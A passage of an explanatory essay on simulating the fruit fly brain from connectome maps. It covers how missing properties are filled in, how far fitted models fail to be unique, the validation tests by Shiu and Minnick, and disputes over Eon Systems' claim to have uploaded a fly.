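The remaining gaps are uneven. In the male CNS, the receiving sites are more complete in the antennal lobes, where odor signals enter the brain, and in the mushroom bodies than in most of the central brain. Its record of the circuits behind learned preferences is therefore better than you would expect from the overall 40 percent. In BANC, the outputs of the Kenyon cells are among the connections with the largest known shortfall, and Minnick and colleagues measured valences, both before and after training, in a network with that shortfall.

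## Filling in what the images do not show

Even if proofreaders attached every fragment, modelers would still have to fill in the properties that the images do not show. The table lists the main properties.

| What the map lacks | How modelers usually fill the gap |
|---|---|
| Sign of a connection | Predict the transmitter from the images and treat it as excitatory or inhibitory |
| Strength of a connection | Multiply the number of synapses by a value that many connections share |
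| Electrical synapses | Leave them out |
| Neuromodulation | Leave it out, or add a rule for one known case, such as dopamine in learning |
| Dynamics of each neuron | Borrow values from recordings of other animals, or fit them to a task |
| Ongoing activity | Leave it out, or add random noise |

Leaving a property out also fills the gap, because the model then treats its value as zero. Modelers have little choice but to leave out electrical synapses in the fly, because *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* points out that nobody has a complete map of them. Neuropeptides are even harder to include. According to the review *Endocrine cybernetics*, researchers who wanted to predict what a neuropeptide does would have to map its receptors on the target neurons and find out how far it spreads before dilution, barriers and enzymes stop it. Neuropeptides help switch an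 animal from one behavior to another, so a model without them lacks part of what sets the animal's preferences.

### Predicting the sign of a connection

People cannot reliably tell from electron microscope images which transmitter a fly neuron releases, but software often can. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a network to do this in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*. They first compiled a list of 356 cell types whose transmitter earlier studies had established, mostly by labeling the cells genetically in other flies. They then found the same cell types in two connectomes and assigned the published transmitter to every synapse of those neurons. Using these examples, they trained the network to choose among six transmitters from image cubes 640 nanometers on a side, centered on the sending site.

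In the images behind FlyWire, the network classified 87 percent of individual synapses correctly on 185 neurons that were not in its training data. Eckstein and colleagues then assumed that a neuron releases only one of the six transmitters, and assigned each neuron the one predicted most often across its synapses. This was correct for 94 percent of neurons with more than 30 presynaptic sites. Across the whole brain, the predictions were correct for 91 percent of the cell types whose transmitter is known.

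The vote helps much less than it would if the mistakes were independent. If they were, and each of a neuron's 31 synapses were classified correctly 87 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong for fewer than one neuron in a million. In the test, it was wrong for about 6 in 100. The mistakes therefore cluster in particular neurons, where the network misclassifies most synapses as those of another transmitter.

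The network did worst on serotonin, correctly predicting only 33 percent of the known serotonin cell types in FlyWire. It also labeled Kenyon cells, which release acetylcholine, as dopamine neurons in both connectomes. When Eckstein and colleagues compared matching neurons in the two connectomes, the predictions differed for only 7.7 percent of them, but the Kenyon cells show that matching predictions can both be wrong. The FlyWire team could correct the Kenyon cells by hand because biologists already knew which transmitter they release. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* warns that other groups may be mislabeled in the same way without anyone knowing.

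The damage from a wrong label depends on which transmitters the network confuses. If it mistakes acetylcholine for GABA, the fly's main inhibitory transmitter, every output of an excitatory neuron becomes inhibitory. Giving the wrong sign to just one neuron, APL, can disturb the whole odor code, because APL limits how many Kenyon cells respond to an odor. Even when the label is correct, the sign can remain uncertain, because a transmitter's effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors.

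### Values from other flies

Most models start from the synapse count to estimate the strength of a connection. The model of Shiu and colleagues gives every synapse the same strength, so ten synapses are twice as strong as five regardless of which cells they connect, an assumption that nothing in the images confirms.

Recordings from other flies can supply better values for properties the images do not show, but better values do not always improve the model. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) built a model of the mushroom body from FlyWire's synapse counts and trained it on 60 odors in sequence, each paired with reward or punishment. Seven physiological properties were unmeasured, so Liu tried 200 combinations of values for them. The model learned well enough to pass with 95 of these combinations.

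The outcome depended mostly on one of the seven properties, the share of Kenyon cells active during an odor that belong to the α′β′ subtype. The other two subtypes are αβ and γ. Other researchers had imaged living flies and found that an average odor activates about 30 percent of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10 percent of the 1,771 αβ cells and 7 percent of the 2,489 γ cells. That makes 275, 177 and 174 active cells, so the α′β′ share is 275/626, or 44 percent. Liu then ran 120 new combinations with the share between 34 and 50 percent. The model passed in one of them, and on average it remembered the odors no better than chance.

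A modeler who adjusted the values until the simulated fly learned would have had a working model, but with a low α′β′ share that the imaging rules out. Liu takes the model's failure at the measured value as a sign that it is missing something, perhaps inhibition specific to one subtype. Tuning would have hidden the omission by adding a compensating error elsewhere. A copy tuned this way could pass every test of learning and still respond differently from the fly when the two errors stop canceling.

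### Fitting the unknowns to a task

Modelers of the fly visual system have made tuning systematic. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. In the model, all neurons of a type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and all connections from one type to another share a strength per synapse. Five synapses from one cell type to another are therefore exactly half as strong as ten between the same two types, but may be stronger or weaker than five between a different pair. This sharing leaves 734 unknown parameters, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

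Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 unknown numbers by training the model. It received clips from *Sintel*, an animated film, and a small second network, the decoder, translated the activity of the model's neurons into an estimate of how each part of the scene was moving. An algorithm then adjusted all the unknowns slightly to reduce the error in that estimate, and repeated this many thousands of times. The decoder receives only one instant of activity, so the fly model has to detect the motion.

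The training used no recordings from flies, so recordings could serve as a test. Lappalainen and colleagues compared the trained models with 26 earlier studies (24 in the preprint). The median of 50 trained models correctly predicted whether each of the 32 cell types with a known preference responds more to light or to dark. The models also reproduced the difference between the fly's first motion detectors, T4 and T5 cells. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges.

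The models needed both the right wiring and training. Models with the right wiring but random parameter values got the light and dark preferences mostly right but did poorly on the direction of motion. Models given only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, predicted activity poorly even after training. For the light and dark preferences, the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) mattered most, which makes errors in predicting transmitters more worrying.

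### Many fits for one wiring

The 50 models had the same wiring and the same task, but started training from different values. They did not all arrive at the same circuit. T4c, one of four subtypes of T4, prefers upward motion in the living fly. The 50 models fell into three groups:

| What T4c prefers in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
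| No direction | 5.357 |

The group with T4c reversed does its task only 0.4 percent worse than the group with T4c correct. In the reversed group, two of the cell types that feed T4 had also swapped their preferences for light and dark, so the model uses a different mechanism to do the task.

Lappalainen and colleagues suggested that task error could still rank the models, since the group with the lowest error was also the most realistic. But when Karaneen and colleagues (2026) retrained such models under nominally identical conditions in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the recordings. Task performance stayed similar from run to run, and tiny differences in error were enough to reorder the groups. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System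 Model*, a later study by Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), required all the T4 and T5 subtypes to be right, and combined values from two of the trained models into a hybrid.

A smaller case makes it easier to see how two fits can be equally good and still disagree. Suppose a fly's tendency to approach a food is

v = a × s − b × q

where s is how sweet the food is, q is how bitter, and the fly approaches if v is above zero. The wiring shows that the sweet pathway excites and the bitter one inhibits, but the strengths a and b are unknown. In all the training foods, the bitterness happens to be half the sweetness.

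| Food | Sweet (s) | Bitter (q) | v with a = 1, b = 1 | v with a = 2, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New | 10 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The two fits agree exactly on every training food, but the first fly approaches the new food and the second turns away from it. Any pair of values with a − b/2 = 1/2 fits the training foods equally well, and a thousand more foods with the same proportions would not rule out any of these pairs. This error cannot be detected from the training data, and it is the kind that matters most here because a value is a disposition that holds in new situations.

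The fitted visual models disagree in the same way. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested all 50 on reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern switches between bright and dark at each step and flies see it move backward. At one speed, 46 of the models also reversed direction. At a somewhat slower speed only 25 did, though 49 still responded correctly to ordinary motion at both speeds. Even when the models agreed with each other, they did not always match the fly. Flies turn in response to certain stationary patterns of gray, but none of the 50 models reproduced this for both versions of the pattern.

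The number of circuits that fit depends on how closely a copy has to match the original. *ApproxBrain* (2026) examined a published circuit model and found that two alternative circuits without one of the original's neurons differed from it on the task by 0.078 and 0.090. Both would pass a limit of 0.10 but fail a limit of 0.05. A stricter limit therefore rules out some of the wrong circuits, but no limit on the training foods would do this in the food example, because the wrong circuits match the original exactly on those foods.

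### What recordings can settle

In the food example, one measurement inside the fly would be enough to find both a and b. With the second training food, the bitter pathway contributes −3 in one fit and −9 in the other, so recording from that pathway would determine b, which would in turn determine a.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out when this succeeds in larger networks. They used a simulated network in place of the brain. They gave a second network the same wiring but not the properties of the individual neurons, such as how steeply a neuron's output rises with its input. The wiring alone often leaves the activity undetermined, because many settings of these properties are possible and predict different activity. They then adjusted the second network until it matched recordings from a few neurons of the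 first, and checked whether it also matched the neurons they had not recorded.

The second network predicted those neurons well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns make up the network's activity, not on how many neurons it has. If five patterns account for nearly everything, a network of 10,000 neurons needs about as many recordings as a network of 1,000. Researchers can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first. For example, keeping only the visual models with the correct T4c preference also selected the right behavior in the two cell types that feed T4c.

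This is the most encouraging result here for copying a brain, but it comes from simulations in which both networks used the same kind of equations. A fly has electrical synapses and peptides that the model lacks, and adjusting the properties the model does include may not make up for them.

Recordings can also make up for some errors in the map. In *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld simulated part of the visual model, with 13,741 neurons and about 434,000 connections, and trained a network to work out the circuit from its activity. In *Robustness to Edge Removal* they first deleted some of the true connections from the map, and in *Robustness to Extra Null Edges* they added false ones. The table gives R², which is 1 when the recovered values match the true ones perfectly.

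| Change to the map | Connection strengths | Time constants | Resting voltages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of connections removed | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 5% removed | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 10% removed | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 20% removed | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| As many false connections as true ones | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Twice as many | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Four times as many | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

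The network recovered the connection strengths well, even with four false connections for every true one, because it learned to set the false ones near zero. It did not recover the resting voltages well. The amount of noise in the simulation may explain this better than the damaged map does, since Allier and colleagues recovered the resting voltages almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) with ten times as much noise and an intact map. Random fluctuations push neurons into states they would not otherwise reach, which provides the variety that the training foods lacked.

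These tests are much easier than the real problem. The network had the activity of every neuron, which nobody can record in a fly, and the deleted connections were chosen at random, unlike those missing from a real connectome. Recovery also applied only to the connections still in the map. Fitted values are also specific to the wiring they were fitted on. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) found that trained models of the fly's compass circuit could fail on a different reconstruction.

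To copy a particular animal, researchers would need both its connectome and recordings of its neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues say that aligned data of both kinds from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Most models therefore fill the gaps with what is typical of the species.

### Averages and the individual

Filling a gap with an average gives every copied animal the same value there. Whatever made the original different in that property is gone, and the copy moves toward the typical animal. If x is the original's score on some preference, m the average of the species, and w the share of the difference between them that comes from measured wiring, then the copy scores roughly

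m + w(x − m)

The invented fly from earlier picks one of two odors 80 times in 100, and the most similar other fly picks it 68 times. Suppose the average fly picks it 60 times, and a quarter of this fly's difference from the average shows up in its synapse counts. The rest lies in the strength of its synapses, which the modeler filled in from the average. The copy then picks the odor 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 times. That is 15 fewer than the original and only 3 fewer than the other fly, so the copy fails even the most lenient of the individual standards. More proofreading would not help, because the example already assumes perfect wiring.

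Learned preferences are especially vulnerable. Learning weakens some Kenyon cell synapses. Unless it also reduces their number or changes them in some other way that the images show, a model that derives strength from synapse counts will give them the strength they had before learning. This systematic error would make the copy of a trained fly behave like an untrained one.

Averaging measurements across animals can also produce a model that behaves like none of them. Suppose a neuron's response is the amount of transmitter it receives times its sensitivity to that transmitter. One fly has the values 1 and 4, another has 4 and 1, and both respond with 4. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which give a response of 6.25, over 50% stronger than in either fly. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out a related problem,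 which is that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation but respond unpredictably to the same disturbance.

The structure animals share may, however, carry most of what matters. The visual model supports this. Lappalainen and colleagues assembled its wiring from two separate datasets, repeated the same local circuit across the whole eye and gave every cell of a type the same properties, yet the model still predicted much of what real neurons do. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and those of T5 into another, did not worsen the predictions, but treating all excitatory cells as one type ruined them. Liu also found results that hardly depended on the unmeasured values. Keeping the dopamine neurons for reward separate from those for punishment, as the real wiring does, improved learning in 88 percent of the combinations of those values in which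 the model could learn, and never made it clearly worse.

Measured wiring may also preserve some individuality. According to a press release on Newswise, researchers used structural MRI scans to simulate the brains of individual mice. They compared the simulations with the same mice's activity and found that individual structure predicted individual function. MRI shows links between brain regions rather than synapses, so the result is only weak evidence about any particular preference.

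The reply seems right for preferences that nearly every fly has, such as a taste for sugar, because average values will probably be enough to reproduce a preference that evolution built into the species' wiring. The evidence that they would also reproduce what one fly learned is much weaker than the success of the visual model suggests. The recordings that confirmed the model came from many flies, none of which had supplied its wiring, so the model that matched them best would be a model of the typical fly.

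## Testing whether behavior survives in a simulated fly

The taste for sugar is also the behavior researchers have tested most thoroughly in a simulated fly. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues used MN9 both to set up and to test their model. They chose the model's one free parameter, the strength of a synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes per second would drive MN9 at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

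The response to sugar was therefore partly guaranteed in advance. It still depends on the wiring, because MN9 responded in every simulation before Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, but in only one of 100 afterward. Better tests look at results nobody tuned the model to produce, such as which other neurons take part and what happens when the fly tastes sugar and something bitter at the same time.

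### What the 91 percent consists of

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues checked, 106 came from a single screen. In the model, they activated 106 cell types from the feeding region one at a time and recorded whether MN9 fired. In living flies, they activated the same cell types with light and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 cell types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

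That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 percent. But a model that predicted "nothing happens" every time would have been right for 92, or 87 percent, so the 10 out of 11 is more impressive than the overall score.

The other 58 predictions were harder, and 84 percent of them were right. One concerned a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to mild salt. In the model they suppressed MN9 instead, though not when the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved the same way. Another prediction, about grooming, concerned two groups of touch-sensing neurons that connect to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model only the first group activated the cell strongly, apparently because the second also excites inhibitory neurons. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. Recordings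 from living flies confirmed the difference between the two groups.

These tests exercise very little of the brain. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Because a silent neuron in this model affects nothing, the outgoing connections of the other 126,945 could have been wrong without changing the result. As with the visual model, the 91 percent is evidence about the typical fly rather than the one whose brain was mapped.

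### Changing the strength and sign of the synapses

Shiu and colleagues tested how much their results depend on their assumptions by changing the synapse strength and repeating all 164 predictions.

| Change to the model | Predictions that stayed the same | Predictions that matched living flies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% |
| Every synapse 30% weaker | 90% | 85% |
| Every synapse 30% stronger | 95% | 88% |
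| Inhibition 50% weaker | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 96% | 89% |

The first two changes are milder than they look, because Shiu and colleagues adjusted the sensory input to compensate. When they weakened the synapses, for example, they made the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster. A copy with weak synapses that lived in the same world as the original would not get this adjustment. Even with the adjustment, water-sensing neurons largely lost their ability to activate MN9. Accuracy may also have fallen further on some predictions than the averages suggest. Six percentage points are about ten predictions, and if all ten were outside the big screen, accuracy on the predictions outside it would have fallen from 84 to about 67 percent.

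Sign errors did more specific damage. Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate, the transmitter of about 24 percent of the neurons, as inhibitory. When they treated it as excitatory instead, many predictions survived, and the altered fly would still accept sugar. But bitter taste no longer suppressed the feeding response, so the fly would have lost one of its simplest reasons to refuse food. False alarms in the large screen also rose from 1 to 16 percent.

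Daniel Asis, an independent researcher, reproduced part of the original work for *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*. Asis built the model from a later version of FlyWire, left out connections with fewer than five synapses, and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the odor pathway. The model met 8 of 13 benchmarks taken from Shiu and colleagues, partly met 3 and failed 2. One failure probably comes from leaving out the smaller connections, which weakens the response to faint sugar, and the other is unexplained.

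Asis also ran five of the benchmarks on the model as Shiu and colleagues released it, and the model passed four. It failed the fifth because a motor neuron's firing rate dropped by 5.2 hertz when the rules allowed only 2, but repeated runs vary by 4 to 6 hertz. The original results therefore seem reproducible, and the poorer score probably has more to do with the modeling choices. Asis changed the floor and the signs together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

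### Fifteen pathways in a second connectome

Minnick and colleagues used the same neurons and synaptic strength with BANC. They picked 15 pathways with known roles in behavior and wrote down three criteria before running any simulations. A pathway had to make its target fire clearly more or less than it did without the stimulus. The effect had to shrink by more than half in a rewired network, where every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but got random partners. The result also had to match what the pathway does in the animal.

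| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Met every criterion (7) | Sugar taste; bitter taste; the looming detectors LPLC2, alone and together with LC4; the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3; the grooming neuron DNg12 |
| Met them only in part or under changed conditions (4) | The giant fiber, which triggers the escape jump; the steering neuron DNa01; the walking neuron DNp09; the backward-walking neuron MDN |
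| Failed (4) | Sugar taste on the legs; LC4 alone; the visual neurons LC16 and LC10a |

The count of seven may be too high. DNa02 and PFL3 passed because they raised the activity of the leg motor neurons on their own side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a living fly turns toward it.

The sugar response barely passed the test, with MN9 firing only 1.9 times a second when the sugar-sensing neurons fired at 200 hertz. At 100 hertz, the rate Shiu and colleagues had used for their calibration, MN9 stayed silent. Water-sensing neurons did not activate MN9, although they do in the earlier model. Since both models use the same equations, the difference must come mainly from the wiring or from how the experimenters stimulated the sensory neurons. BANC's many missing synapses are a plausible cause, because the water response was also the most impaired when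 Shiu and colleagues weakened every synapse by 30 percent.

Whether a pathway drove its target depended mostly on its share of the target's input. LPLC2 provides 6.5 percent of the synapses onto the giant fiber and drove it strongly. LC4 provides 2.2 percent and drove it only when stimulated harder than in the scored test. Seven pathways that provide 0.03 percent or less of their targets' input never drove them. Minnick and colleagues conclude that a pathway can drive its target if it supplies about 2 percent or more of the target's input. They add that this cutoff is specific to their model's synaptic strength and firing threshold.

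The rule gives a rough idea of how much loss each pathway could tolerate. If the giant fiber kept all its other inputs, LPLC2 could lose about 70 percent of its synapses before its share fell to 2 percent, while LC4 could lose only about 9 percent. Nobody has run this test. A loss that affected every input equally would also weaken all the inputs without changing their shares.

Some failures came from missing electrical synapses rather than lost chemical ones. The giant fiber makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump motor neurons, 0.5 percent of their input, because in the living fly electrical synapses carry much of the signal. Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand on each side to stand in for the electrical synapses. When each added connection was as strong as 104 chemical synapses, the motor neurons began to follow the giant fiber, and at 208 they fired once for each of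 its spikes.

Steering failed for a different reason. In a walking fly, DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, which turns the fly that way. The model has no spontaneous firing, so its leg motor neurons have no activity to reduce. Minnick and colleagues therefore gave every neuron random input at 2 hertz. The left DNa01 then lowered leg activity on its own side, as it should, and DNa02 nearly reached the required effect. But the same background activity pushed the response to sugar below its threshold, and no single level of background activity made both steering and feeding work.

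### Finding the food

For the navigation tests, Minnick and colleagues connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of the fly's body. Every 50 milliseconds, a program converted the odor at the fly's head and the dark shapes it saw into sensory neuron firing, ran the network, and adjusted the fly's steps based on the activity of the leg motor neurons. Twenty simulated flies walked through nine walled arenas containing a total of 32 odor sources. The flies all had the same brain and differed only in random input and starting conditions, so they are repeated runs of one copy.

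| Simulated fly | Sources reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired, with the same connection counts and signs | 5.80 (18%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |
| Program that knows where the sources are but stops at walls | 29.00 (91%) |
| The same program, sliding along walls | 32.00 (100%) |

The gap between the first two rows is large and consistent. The worst fly with the measured wiring reached 27 sources, and the best rewired fly reached 11. So the result depends on which neurons connect to which, not just on how many connections each neuron has.

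The senses also matter. Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands of successful flies and played them back in flies that started rotated by 30 degrees with their senses disconnected. These flies reached 2 percent of the sources, compared with 94 percent for flies that started in the same rotated direction with their senses working.

However, counting arrivals can miss flaws, as it did with the weakly trained flies, and this score is too close to the maximum to show small flaws.

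### Removing neurons

Minnick and colleagues tested a simulated fly in an arena with three odor sources, removing a growing share of its neurons and counting how many sources it still reached. Their results are the closest thing to a damage curve for a simulated fly.

| Neurons removed | Sources reached, of 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| 5% at random | 2.53 |
| 10% at random | 2.20 |
| 20% at random | 2.50 |
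| 30% at random | 1.30 |
| 50% at random | 0.30 |
| 70% at random | 0.18 |
| The 1% with the most synapses | 0.00 |
| The 1% with the most synapses, central brain only | 0.78 |

The tolerance depends heavily on how many sources the fly may lose on average. If the limit is one source, the tolerance is 20 percent error. If the limit is half a source, 5 percent passes, 10 percent fails, and 20 percent barely passes. This inconsistency is probably noise, since each average comes from about 20 runs, so the cautious estimate is 5 percent.

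Averages near 2.5 also obscure differences between individual flies. In a separate test, Minnick and colleagues removed 4,608 random neurons, about 2.7 percent of the total, and the flies reached an average of 2.55 sources. Seventeen of the 20 flies reached all three sources, and the other three reached none. Someone who wanted to preserve a particular fly would care more about those three failures than about the average.

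Removing the most connected 1 percent of neurons nearly silenced the leg motor neurons, and the body fell over in more than half of those runs. A fly that can't walk can't show whether it still wants to reach the odor, so we can't tell whether navigation also failed. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot separate walking from navigation.

The curve is an imperfect guide to reconstruction errors, because real maps mostly lose synapses rather than whole neurons. Removing 20 percent of the neurons at random also removes about a third of the connections, but it leaves every connection between the surviving neurons intact, which no imaging method would do. Minnick and colleagues also spared the neurons that link the network to the body, such as the smell receptors and the leg motor neurons. They started from BANC, which was already missing most of its synapses, so the percentages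 measure damage on top of an existing loss.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

A simulated body can make a poor copy of a brain seem accurate. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to groom dust from its antennae, and eats, with the activity of a simulated brain shown beside it. *The first multi behavior brain upload*, published by Human Progress, attributed the behaviors to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also gave the accuracy of the model by Shiu and colleagues as 95 percent, which matches the result of their large screening experiment but not the overall figure of 91 percent.

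Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes connecting a brain model by Shiu and colleagues to a simulated body, NeuroMechFly. The model's first author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One sets the forward speed, two kinds set the direction, others start grooming, and activity in MN9 represents eating. The commands go to controllers that engineers had already trained to move like a fly.

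The brain therefore determines when the fly walks, turns or grooms, but the controllers produce the movements. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for building a working system, but the video can prove little, because a short program that started grooming when dust appeared and eating when the fly touched sugar would produce a similar one. Eon Systems also writes that the links between brain and body were chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" by hand, and that the simulated vision is "decorative" because it hardly affects behavior.

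Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with a stranger demonstration. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a simulated fly's body to a nematode worm's connectome and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, and since a worm has no legs, the skill must have come from the training.

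In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might also produce a walking fly. The article says Eon joined the parts with reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen links to controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's objection applies either way. Swapping the connectome for a random one and seeing whether the behavior changes would test it, but Eon's account reports no such test.

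Much of the dispute was about the word "upload". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, had said the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Eon adviser Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised against saying so without very good evidence. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy, and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. Carboncopies, the foundation Linssen and Koene belong to, called for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

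The critics are right that Eon's fly should not be called an upload. An upload in the usual sense would have to reproduce a particular fly, which is criterion 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list. Eon's fly does not meet even criterion 4, which requires reproducing a generic fly, because it has only a handful of behaviors. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

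### Flies that play video games

The same problem came up again on a larger scale when Janelia and Google released the finished male CNS map on September 3, 2026. Two days later, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed it controlling a fly in Minecraft, as 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026). Events in the game stimulated the network, and its activity influenced the fly's next action. *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) covered versions that played Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In the Doom version, by a software engineer at Coinbase, each frame stimulated sensory neurons, according to Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026).

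In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these projects and found that most of those with available code lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it was overtrained on a single song and could not play others, so it hardly used what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself during training, which in Mineault's view puts the connectome "beside the point".

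A new song is a good test because it shows whether the fly is responding to the world or repeating a learned sequence. A fly that fails is disposed to make certain movements in a certain order, but not to hit the blocks.

### The same check on the navigating fly

Minnick and colleagues did better than Eon on this point. Nothing in their interface was trained to find food, and they ran the random-network comparison that Turaga and others wanted. But they wrote the turning rule by hand. The program compares the odor on the left and right, then turns the fly by an amount that depends on the valence it reads from the network.

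An experiment by Minnick and colleagues shows how much the rule contributes. The rewired fly reached an average of 0.10 of the three sources in the arena. When they fixed its valence at 1.44, close to the normal value, and left the rest of its scrambled brain alone, it reached an average of 2.55.

A simulated fly with almost entirely wrong wiring can find most of the food if one number is right. The measured wiring produces that number through several layers of neurons, and the rewired network does not. The 95 percent figure is good evidence for this, but, as Minnick and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the network computes which way to turn.

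They also tested steering with every turning rule switched off, by driving single command neurons and letting the leg motor neurons move the body. Driving the left DNa01 turned the fly 116 degrees left, and driving the right one turned it 150 degrees right. In rewired flies, driving either one turned the body left. This steering does come from the wiring, but only while the smell receptors supply some ongoing activity. Without that activity, driving the left DNa01 turned the fly right.

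The other command neurons did less well. Stimulating DNp09 turned the simulated fly in the correct direction but slowed it down, whereas a living fly walks forward. Stimulating DNa02 on either side produced a slight right turn, hardly different from no stimulation. Yet the simulated fly had reached 95 percent of the sources in the nine arenas using the same network, including the faulty DNa02.

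## Testing whether preferences and learning survive

The valence that steers this simulated fly comes from the mushroom body, where flies learn which odors to approach and which to avoid. An odor preference that experience can reverse is the closest thing to a value that anyone has tested in a connectome model. Researchers can look for this preference in the synapses that learning changes, in the neurons that drive approach and avoidance, and in where the fly walks. A change in one of these does not always appear in the others.

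### From an odor to a turn

An odor activates receptor neurons in the fly's antennae. Receptor neurons of the same type send their axons to the same glomerulus, one of about 50 small balls of synapses in the antennal lobe. Local neurons link the glomeruli with each other. In each glomerulus, the receptor neurons excite projection neurons, which then excite Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. In a living fly, only 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells respond to any one odor.

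In BANC, 4,504 Kenyon cells pass the signal to 104 mushroom body output neurons. Minnick and colleagues classified these output neurons mostly by their transmitters, with 75 driving approach, 25 driving avoidance, and 4 left unassigned.

When something bad happens to a fly while it smells an odor, certain neurons release dopamine in parts of the mushroom body where most output neurons drive approach. The dopamine weakens the synapses of the Kenyon cells that are active at the time. The next time the fly smells the odor, those Kenyon cells excite the approach neurons less, while the avoidance neurons fire about as much as before, so the fly turns away. An odor that activates other Kenyon cells still attracts the fly, because their synapses have not changed.

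Minnick and colleagues calculate valence as

v = (A − B) / 37.35

where A and B are the numbers of spikes from the approach and avoidance neurons in 50 milliseconds. The divisor only sets the scale. Before training, A is 103 and B is 50, so v is 1.42. After six training episodes of six seconds each, A is 37 and B is 49, so v is −0.32. (The unrounded averages give 1.41 and −0.33.) Untrained flies typically came within 0.15 millimeters of the odor source, while trained flies came no closer than about 20 millimeters.

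Each synapse that can learn has a trace of its Kenyon cell's recent firing, which fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. While the dopamine signal is on, the synapse weakens in proportion to this trace, the output neuron's firing and a learning rate that the researchers choose. In living flies the synapse weakens even when the output neuron cannot fire, so Minnick and colleagues repeated the main tests without the output neuron's firing in the rule and reached the same conclusions.

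### Removing the mushroom body

To test how much the approach depends on the mushroom body, Minnick and colleagues disconnected all 4,608 of its Kenyon cells and output neurons. None of the 20 flies then reached any of the three odor sources in the arena. They walked as well as before, with leg motor neurons firing at 152 hertz instead of 154, and covered slightly more ground. The flies that lost 4,608 random neurons still reached 2.55 of the three sources on average, although their leg motor neurons fired 15 percent less.

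The simulated fly stopped approaching odors partly because of the experiment's design. Its turning rule depends on the valence, which is zero without output neurons. In a living fly, odor signals also reach the lateral horn, a region that contributes to innate responses. The lateral horn kept firing normally in the damaged simulation, but the program doesn't use its activity to steer toward odors. We therefore can't infer from this experiment whether a living fly without a mushroom body would stop approaching odors.

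### How behavior hides a changed preference

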